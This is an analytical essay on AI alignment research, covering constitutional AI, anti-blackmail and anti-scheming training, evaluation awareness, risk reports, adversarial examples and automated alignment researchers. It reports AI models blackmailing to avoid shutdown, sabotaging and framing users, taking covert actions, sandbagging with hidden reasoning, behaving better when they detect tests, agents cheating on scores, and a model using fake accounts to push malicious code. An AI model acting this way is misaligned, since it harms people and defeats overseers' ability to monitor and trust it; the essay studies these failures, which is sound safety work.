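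Next, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chooses between them according to one of the principles. The researchers use these choices, along with human choices about which answers are more helpful, to train a preference model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing the method:

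1. They wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, since some might come to outperform people.
2. Their previous assistant was too evasive. It often refused to discuss controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation.
3. People can read a short list of principles, but nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human ratings.
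4. Developers could change the assistant's objective without collecting new ratings.

The evasiveness was a failure mode in the full sense because the researchers knew its cause. Crowdworkers had rewarded the previous assistant for answering harmful requests evasively. The hope of supervising more capable systems was much less specific. Bai and colleagues wrote that it depended on the supervisor staying aligned and becoming more capable along with the system it supervises, but they didn't describe how either condition might fail.

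The constitution was the least developed part of the method. Bai and colleagues chose about ten principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes". They thought that a larger group should later rewrite the principles and that developers should adapt them to each use. So in 2022 they had a working procedure for enforcing principles before they had thought hard about which ones to enforce.

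Crowdworkers compared answers from different models and picked the more helpful or more harmless one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. At any given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained on human ratings alone.

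The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older models had learned from people who rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues disclosed this, and avoiding evasion was one of their stated aims. The result is good evidence that AI ratings can replace human ratings of harm, but it doesn't show that AI ratings are better than human ratings collected under the new instructions.

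The experiment also provides little evidence about supervising systems that people can't judge, because crowdworkers could judge all the answers. A preliminary test, in which models chose the better of two answers to each of 438 questions, has the same limitation. The largest models did almost as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human ratings, but the researchers had written the correct choices themselves.

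### From harmful answers to harmful actions

A year later, Anthropic applied the method to a subtler problem. Training on human ratings had mostly removed openly harmful answers, but models sometimes expressed a desire for power or survival. When someone asked a helpful-only model how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, chose five traits to train against: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, an insistence on having an identity, and a tendency to seek risk. They wrote four principles against each trait and trained a preference model on AI ratings based on those principles. They trained another using a much shorter constitution, whose instruction to the AI judge was roughly to do "what's best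 for humanity".

The general constitution did slightly worse at discouraging the traits. But an assistant trained with it expressed much less desire for power than one trained with the usual principles, and crowdworkers rated it almost as harmless. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and they leave less for the AI judge to decide. Under a single principle about humanity's good, the judge has to settle most of the moral questions, and nobody can fully inspect its reasoning.

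The tests covered only what models say. One tested whether the model would agree that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals, with "no" counted as harmless. Kundu and colleagues stressed that they made no claim about whether models have desires, but they argued that statements expressing them could become dangerous once a model's written reasoning guides its actions.

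A model's stated values turned out to be a poor guide to its actions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety, says that earlier Claude models with a chance to blackmail someone often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail is unethical, then decided that it was justified in this case. Such a model could pass a test of stated values and still commit blackmail.

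Anthropic documented this behaviour in 2025, using the fictional scenarios in which a model faces a shutdown. All the leading models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were surprisingly likely to blackmail someone. Since other companies' models did this too, Anthropic's constitution probably wasn't the cause, but it hadn't prevented the blackmail either. The company later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes.

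In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution of more than 20,000 words. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but most of it explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways and leaves the model to apply those reasons. Anthropic also asks Claude to give special priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. In 2022, Anthropic used its principles mainly as instructions for criticising and comparing answers, but it also trains Claude on the text of the new constitution.

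### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues used this approach against blackmail, sabotage and framing, which they had traced mainly to safety training that did not cover tool use. They suspected that a model facing an unfamiliar scenario treats it as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI would in fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when they gave it a name other than Claude.

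Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, keeping only answers in which it declined to misbehave. Surprisingly, this made little difference. To improve the answers, they then added instructions when generating them, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The model still declined to misbehave, but now it usually explained its ethical reasons. In one answer, it noted that altering performance data would mean falsifying records, and planned to object openly to an unfair way of measuring performance.

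The researchers also created conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Here the model has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. The table shows average rates of misbehaviour across the three kinds of test.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that decline to misbehave | About 30 million | 15% |
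| Similar scenarios, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on a set 28 times its size. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers produced the advice. They had a model draft a dilemma, improve it and write an answer. The model then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. Without this last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

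So the advice's difference from the tests doesn't fully explain why it worked. Without the rewriting, the advice did slightly worse than the first set of test-like scenarios, though that set was much larger. Most of the benefit came from the rewriting, which closely resembles the critique and revision of 2022. Bai and colleagues developed that procedure to fix rude and evasive answers, three years before anyone at Anthropic reported the blackmail.

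Another experiment taught models the constitution more directly, by training them on AI-written documents about it and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, much as a model first learns from ordinary text. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained what the AI character was thinking, including how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

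These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The 65% is for blackmail alone, and the models in these experiments had received little other safety training. A 19% rate of blackmail would still be alarming in a product, so developers would need to combine the documents with other training.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, which changes a model further after it has been trained on the documents. They gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the constitution, and those three kept their advantage to the end. In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, although the model never needed the tools. Misbehaviour on the tests then fell somewhat faster during training, which fits their diagnosis that the original training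 had too little variety.

Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model still doesn't fully identify with the character they are trying to teach.

### Why training close to the test can hide a problem

A test is useful as a sample of situations that developers can't check one by one. Training on situations like those in the test makes the sample unrepresentative. To use invented numbers, suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of difficult situations, and one in a hundred of those situations resembles the test. If training reduces misbehaviour to 1% in the situations that resemble the test and changes nothing else, the score improves twentyfold, but the overall rate falls only from 20% to 19.8%. Developers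 can also no longer use the test to detect the misbehaviour that remains.

Something like this happened in the experiments, where training on the test-like scenarios did not improve behaviour on held-out measures. The model trained on ethical advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI investigator tries to provoke many kinds of misbehaviour. Since the advice looked nothing like the blackmail tests, the model could hardly have learned the right response to those particular scenarios. It more likely learned something general about how to weigh a goal against the means of reaching it.

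Narrowly aimed training did worse here than general-purpose training of equal size, and it also spoiled the measurement. This counts against critics who expect a general-purpose technique to do worse than one aimed at a stated danger. Kutasov and colleagues still think narrow training is reasonable for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak, but they see blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem.

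But the researchers did need a well-defined failure. They used the blackmail tests to find a gap in their safety training, then compared many versions of their data by how much each reduced the rate of misbehaviour. Selecting data this way carries the usual risk of optimising a proxy, but the alignment assessment gives some protection because it covers far more than the three scenarios.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the vanishing misbehaviour

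Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an almost perfect record on these tests. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts, half with extended reasoning switched on. The model took a deceptive action twice without extended reasoning and never with it. It was also far more likely than earlier models to say that some ethical boundaries are never acceptable to cross.

This record is open to doubt for two reasons. Kutasov and colleagues later disclosed that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests. In situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the newer material. The 52,000 prompts were also variations on only a few basic situations, so they provide much less evidence than 52,000 separate situations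 would.

The other reason is evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. Haiku 4.5 did this too. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish Haiku 4.5's full results on the same kind of test because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations.

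Anthropic's researchers examined Sonnet 4.5's internals to find out how much recognising tests affected its behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that internal patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and that they became active when the model read the emails in a blackmail scenario. When the researchers weakened these patterns by steering, the model mentioned tests much less often, and its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

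Neither figure is the model's true rate. The 8% could be too low, because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness, or too high, because changing a model's internal activity can also disturb its behaviour in unrelated ways.

Evaluation awareness greatly weakens the evidence from a clean result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never fail a safe one. A clean result then reduces the chance of misalignment to about 1%. But if half of misaligned models would recognise the tests and behave well in them, and the tests catch 90% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 6%.

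Training on thousands of staged temptations may well have taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise them. That training probably isn't the only cause of evaluation awareness, since awareness kept rising in later models. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed its constitution better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 had, but mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to differ between most tests and real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects of this awareness on behaviour. Still, constitutional training and evaluation awareness can both raise a model's score, and here they increased together.

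### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment has a similar history. The company introduced it in December 2024 to make its reasoning models follow written safety policies, such as rules about which requests to refuse. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy, reasoning about how the policy applies. A second model discards the poor answers. Developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers.

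*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether the method also works against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. The researchers used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. They replaced the safety policies with principles against such actions.

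Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. As with the ethical advice, a method that developers had built for something else also reduced a danger they specified later. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would still take about four covert actions in every 1,000 such tasks, though the tasks were designed to elicit covert actions and ordinary work would probably do so less often.

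The researchers thought that a method against scheming should also work on a model that already has a bad goal. They trained a hidden goal into a model and then applied deliberative alignment, which largely stopped it from pursuing that goal. They still found misbehaviour when they made further attempts to provoke it.

They also checked whether the improvement depended on evaluation awareness. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it believed it wasn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%. This check works only while models reason in language people can read.

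Two companies, using different methods, achieved large reductions in misbehaviour and ran into the same difficulty. The reductions are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one company's data, but we still don't know how much of each would remain if the models did not suspect they were being tested.

### Misbehaviour on the live internet

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had never seen Claude do anything in the real world as egregious as the blackmail in its tests. Several serious incidents followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error let them reach the internet.

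In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

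Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate can't be compared with the blackmail rates, because the task was different and called for hacking. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the newer training to every released model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably received it. The result doesn't show that constitutional training had no effect, since nobody knows how the same model would have behaved without it.

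The failure also differed in kind from those in the blackmail tests, where a model typically acts to protect itself or its long-term goals. Anthropic attributed the 2026 incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A model could learn never to blackmail anyone to avoid a shutdown and still have both faults. In a related warning, Kutasov and colleagues had written that they didn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit errors in its rewards if other parts of training encouraged it.

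Anthropic and the institute, an outside evaluator, both investigated further and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that, a year after Sonnet 4.5, the two organisations still disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were in a test.

### How much of the assurance comes from training

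The experiments are good evidence of some progress. Anthropic found a failure, identified a likely cause and greatly reduced the failure in its tests. It also has good evidence that training on explanations of principles carries over to new situations better than training on demonstrations of correct behaviour, at least in its small and medium-sized models. OpenAI and Apollo Research can also claim a large reduction in covert actions on unfamiliar tests. None of these results measures how a model behaves when it is confident it isn't being tested. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's 0% rate on the blackmail tests doesn't guarantee safety, and that their methods can't rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

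A company that wants to argue that its models are safe therefore needs other evidence, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines several kinds. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the current models' training, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic rates two of these arguments as making such misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". The arguments may also share a weakness, because experience with earlier models came partly from similar alignment tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

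The report also claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Developers can test for these skills by asking a model to use them, so the evidence doesn't depend on whether the model is inclined to behave well, although a model could still hide what it can do.

One such evaluation in the Sonnet 4.5 system card tests whether a model can misbehave very rarely. The model must print the word "BACKDOOR" at least once over many separate runs, but never in the 10% of runs that developers inspect. It has no random number generator and can't remember its other runs. Over 1,000 runs, its best strategy is to print the word with a probability of about 1 in 390 each time, which would succeed about 70% of the time. No model that Anthropic tested could succeed in simulations of more than 1,000 runs, and real models handle far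 more requests.

Another test was less reassuring. When Sonnet 4.5 could reason where the monitoring system couldn't see, it cut its performance on a coding task by more than a third without raising much more suspicion. Without hidden reasoning, it did no better than earlier models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's overall argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that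 Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. After seeing non-public examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

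If METR is right, falling rates of misbehaviour explain only a small part of why the models of mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The rest of the explanation will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic warns that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

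## Does defining the problem first work better?

Critics of solution-first work imply that research goes better when people define the problem first, but they rarely compare the two approaches. Three problems that researchers defined fairly early allow a rough comparison: the mistakes image classifiers make after tiny changes to a picture, the difficulty of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, and ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure.

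### An exact problem with few real attackers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that an image classifier could label a picture correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers soon turned this into a mathematical problem. Take a classifier *f*, an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and a loss *L* that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change *δ*, whose size can't exceed a limit *ε*. The worst the attacker can do is

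max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

The defender tries to minimize this worst case, averaged over many images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may usually raise or lower each number by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes this small can still fool a classifier because their effects can add up. A very simple classifier might rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiply each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. If every number changes by the full 8 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.017. An attacker who changes every number in the harmful direction moves the total by 0.96, about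 55 times as much.

Because the limit was explicit, researchers could expose false claims. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, staying within the limits each defence's designers had chosen, so the designers couldn't dismiss the attacks as out of scope. Real progress was slower, but people could measure it. A defence that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 had a robust accuracy of about 46% on CIFAR-10, and by 2024 the best entries on a public leaderboard had passed 70%.

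It was less clear who would carry out such attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that few real attackers have to keep their changes so small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can send any picture that gets the advert across, whether or not it resembles an innocent one. They accepted that some sets of rules would not match a realistic case, but wanted anyone who studied a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where those rules would apply.

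A defence against tiny changes to images can even help an attacker who isn't limited to them. Madry and colleagues' training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from about 95% to 87%. An attacker who tried 20 unaltered images would have had about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the undefended classifier got wrong, and about a 93% chance with the defended one.

The narrow problem can still serve as a first hurdle, as Carlini and colleagues argue, but a defence that clears it may protect nobody.

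Chatbots later gave the field real attackers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the search methods from image research to find strings of characters that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The strings can look like gibberish because the attacker is the user, so there is no other person to deceive. The attack methods were therefore useful for chatbots, but the limit on the size of the change did not apply.

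Image researchers had learned years earlier to test a defence against attackers who adapt to it, but this habit did not fully carry over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

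### A careful definition without an accepted method

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow. The system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People choose a plan whose forecast shows the diamond still in place.

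A thief could defeat this arrangement by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor may have to infer the theft to forecast the video correctly. Its internal activity would then contain that information, even though the video looks fine. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to read this activity and give an honest answer about whether the diamond is still there.

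People can only train the reporter on scenes they can judge themselves. An honest reporter, which translates the information in the predictor, would do well on those scenes. So would a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe, which Christiano and colleagues called a human simulator. The two give the same answers until the thief puts up the picture. After that, the honest reporter would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

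More training data of the same kind doesn't help, and mistakes in the data favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, training penalises the honest reporter 20 times but never penalises the human simulator, which repeats their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions through a game in which one person proposes a training strategy and another describes a plausible situation where it would still produce the human simulator. For example, training could favour simpler reporters, on the assumption that imitating a person is complicated. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be even more complicated, and the predictor may already contain a model of people that the reporter can reuse. Favouring faster reporters has a similar difficulty. In early 2022 the centre invited proposals from the public, received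 197 and paid $274,000 in prizes, but nobody solved the problem.

The definition has been useful because it lets researchers reject a bad idea in an afternoon instead of after a year of experiments. But it is incomplete, because nobody can say precisely what it means for a network to know something. Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrated on questions with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond is there.

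Researchers usually experiment on a version of the problem that they have built and know the answer to. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. When the researchers trained the probes on easy questions and tested them on harder ones, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the probes against the truth because they had planted the mistakes, and nobody could make that check in the vault example.

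A more recent tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026). Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other. The same pattern appeared in 20 models hiding a secret word. Developers might want to build an oracle from their most capable model, since a weaker oracle may not be able to interpret that model, but the oracle could then share the fault they are looking for.

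In August 2026, nearly five years after the problem was published, researchers at Anthropic still cited it as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. So Wentworth's Alice, who understood the problem and then gave up on it, isn't far-fetched.

### Ten failures that already had scores

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment on problems that were already well defined. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, each with several public benchmarks. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings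 before trying again.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model starts at *b* on a benchmark where 1 is perfect and ends at *s*, the method has closed (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which strongly penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The table gives the best results from the first version of the paper.

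| Failure | Behaviour | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
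| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
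| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Chen and colleagues guarded against training too close to a known test. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they didn't know about a further, hidden benchmark. On that benchmark, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them did better than untrained models in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents its own scenarios. However, when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. So a single measurable definition of deception or sycophancy would not have been enough, and researchers needed several different ones.

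The improvements came with lower scores for following instructions, a drawback that is only partly visible in the main results. To prevent an agent from making a model safer by making it useless, the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But Chen and colleagues' appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to pass the check, which could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Still, chance is unlikely to explain all ten falls. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times.

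Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, nevertheless said that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". A precise measurement made this overstatement easy to find but did not prevent it. The researchers were more careful when they revised the paper, which was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They removed "reliably", specified that the failures were well characterised, and changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it.

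### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented all 30 ideas. For each of the seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher.

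Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the people submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted a score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above average by luck alone. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, partly because a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an hour.

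The contest is therefore better evidence that feedback helps than that AI researchers are superior. That still matters here, because a measurable definition provides feedback. In a further experiment, the team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

The agents started with defined problems, but they mostly built on techniques that other people had developed, some for different purposes. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a general way of training a model to favour one answer over another. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with editing the internal direction that controls a model's refusals, which interpretability researchers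 had found in 2024. When the team removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the team ran each version only once. If all researchers had waited for exact problem definitions, the agents might have had fewer techniques to build on.

Chen and colleagues had also selected problems on which progress was likely. They used a model for a given failure only if its starting scores were neither very low nor nearly perfect, and then chose the model with the most room to improve. This was sensible for their purpose, but we can't infer from their results how quickly agents would make progress on a typical alignment problem. The study also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet and failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues expect the second kind to be much slower to study, since each attempt takes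 so long.

### Choosing problems when AI systems can search for solutions

If AI systems become much faster at finding solutions, people will spend more of their time deciding what to solve. Suppose a project takes three weeks to decide what to measure and seven weeks to find a method that works. If AI makes the search 20 times as fast, the seven weeks shrink to about two and a half days, and deciding what to measure takes up 90% of the project's new total time. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine them.

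An earlier experiment shows how much can depend on defining the problem first. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a simplified form of scalable oversight, which is otherwise hard to measure. A score for it already existed, on which 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But the score can be calculated only when the correct answers are known, and the full problem concerns tasks for which people don't have them.

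AI systems are also becoming good at designing experiments once someone has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research tasks and had a separate AI agent write all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power on average. The 95% confidence interval for its compute advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the advantage may be small. The tasks were in AI development, not safety, and Sherburn didn't test whether models can pick the right problem.

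Baig, Joren and Benton came closer to testing that in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, and selected 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently and clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and the other models did about as well as guessing.

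Each proposal answered a motivating question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted questions by working backwards from human researchers' proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer each question. When models compared proposals, they gave too much weight to how well each one answered its question, even though their instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs. A model that prefers proposals for fitting a question might be a poor judge of whether that question was the right one.

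The models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses could easily score between 40% and 60%, so even the lowest score doesn't mean that a model judges worse than chance. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but it didn't reliably help the four other models Baig and colleagues tested this way.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the researchers had talked through their disagreements in pairs before giving final scores, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little for a decision that could occupy someone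 for months.

Before those discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. So choosing problems may be scarce work, but not because people do it well and AI systems don't. People are often unsure too, and even when they agree, they may not have chosen the most important problem.

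A mistake in defining the problem could do more harm as the search improves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" even if none of the AI agents is scheming, because people might not notice the agents' errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. Three of the four researchers also worked on the safety case for debate, so they know how many assumptions a safety case can contain.

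A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gave an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. Engineers had checked whether the automation met its specification, but more checks of that kind would not have revealed that pilots misunderstood what it was doing. Specialists in human behaviour, from outside the engineers' field, had to introduce the idea of "mode confusion". An AI system that searches for the best score on a fixed set of tests could similarly miss a problem that those tests don't measure.

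In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues reported no method that came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

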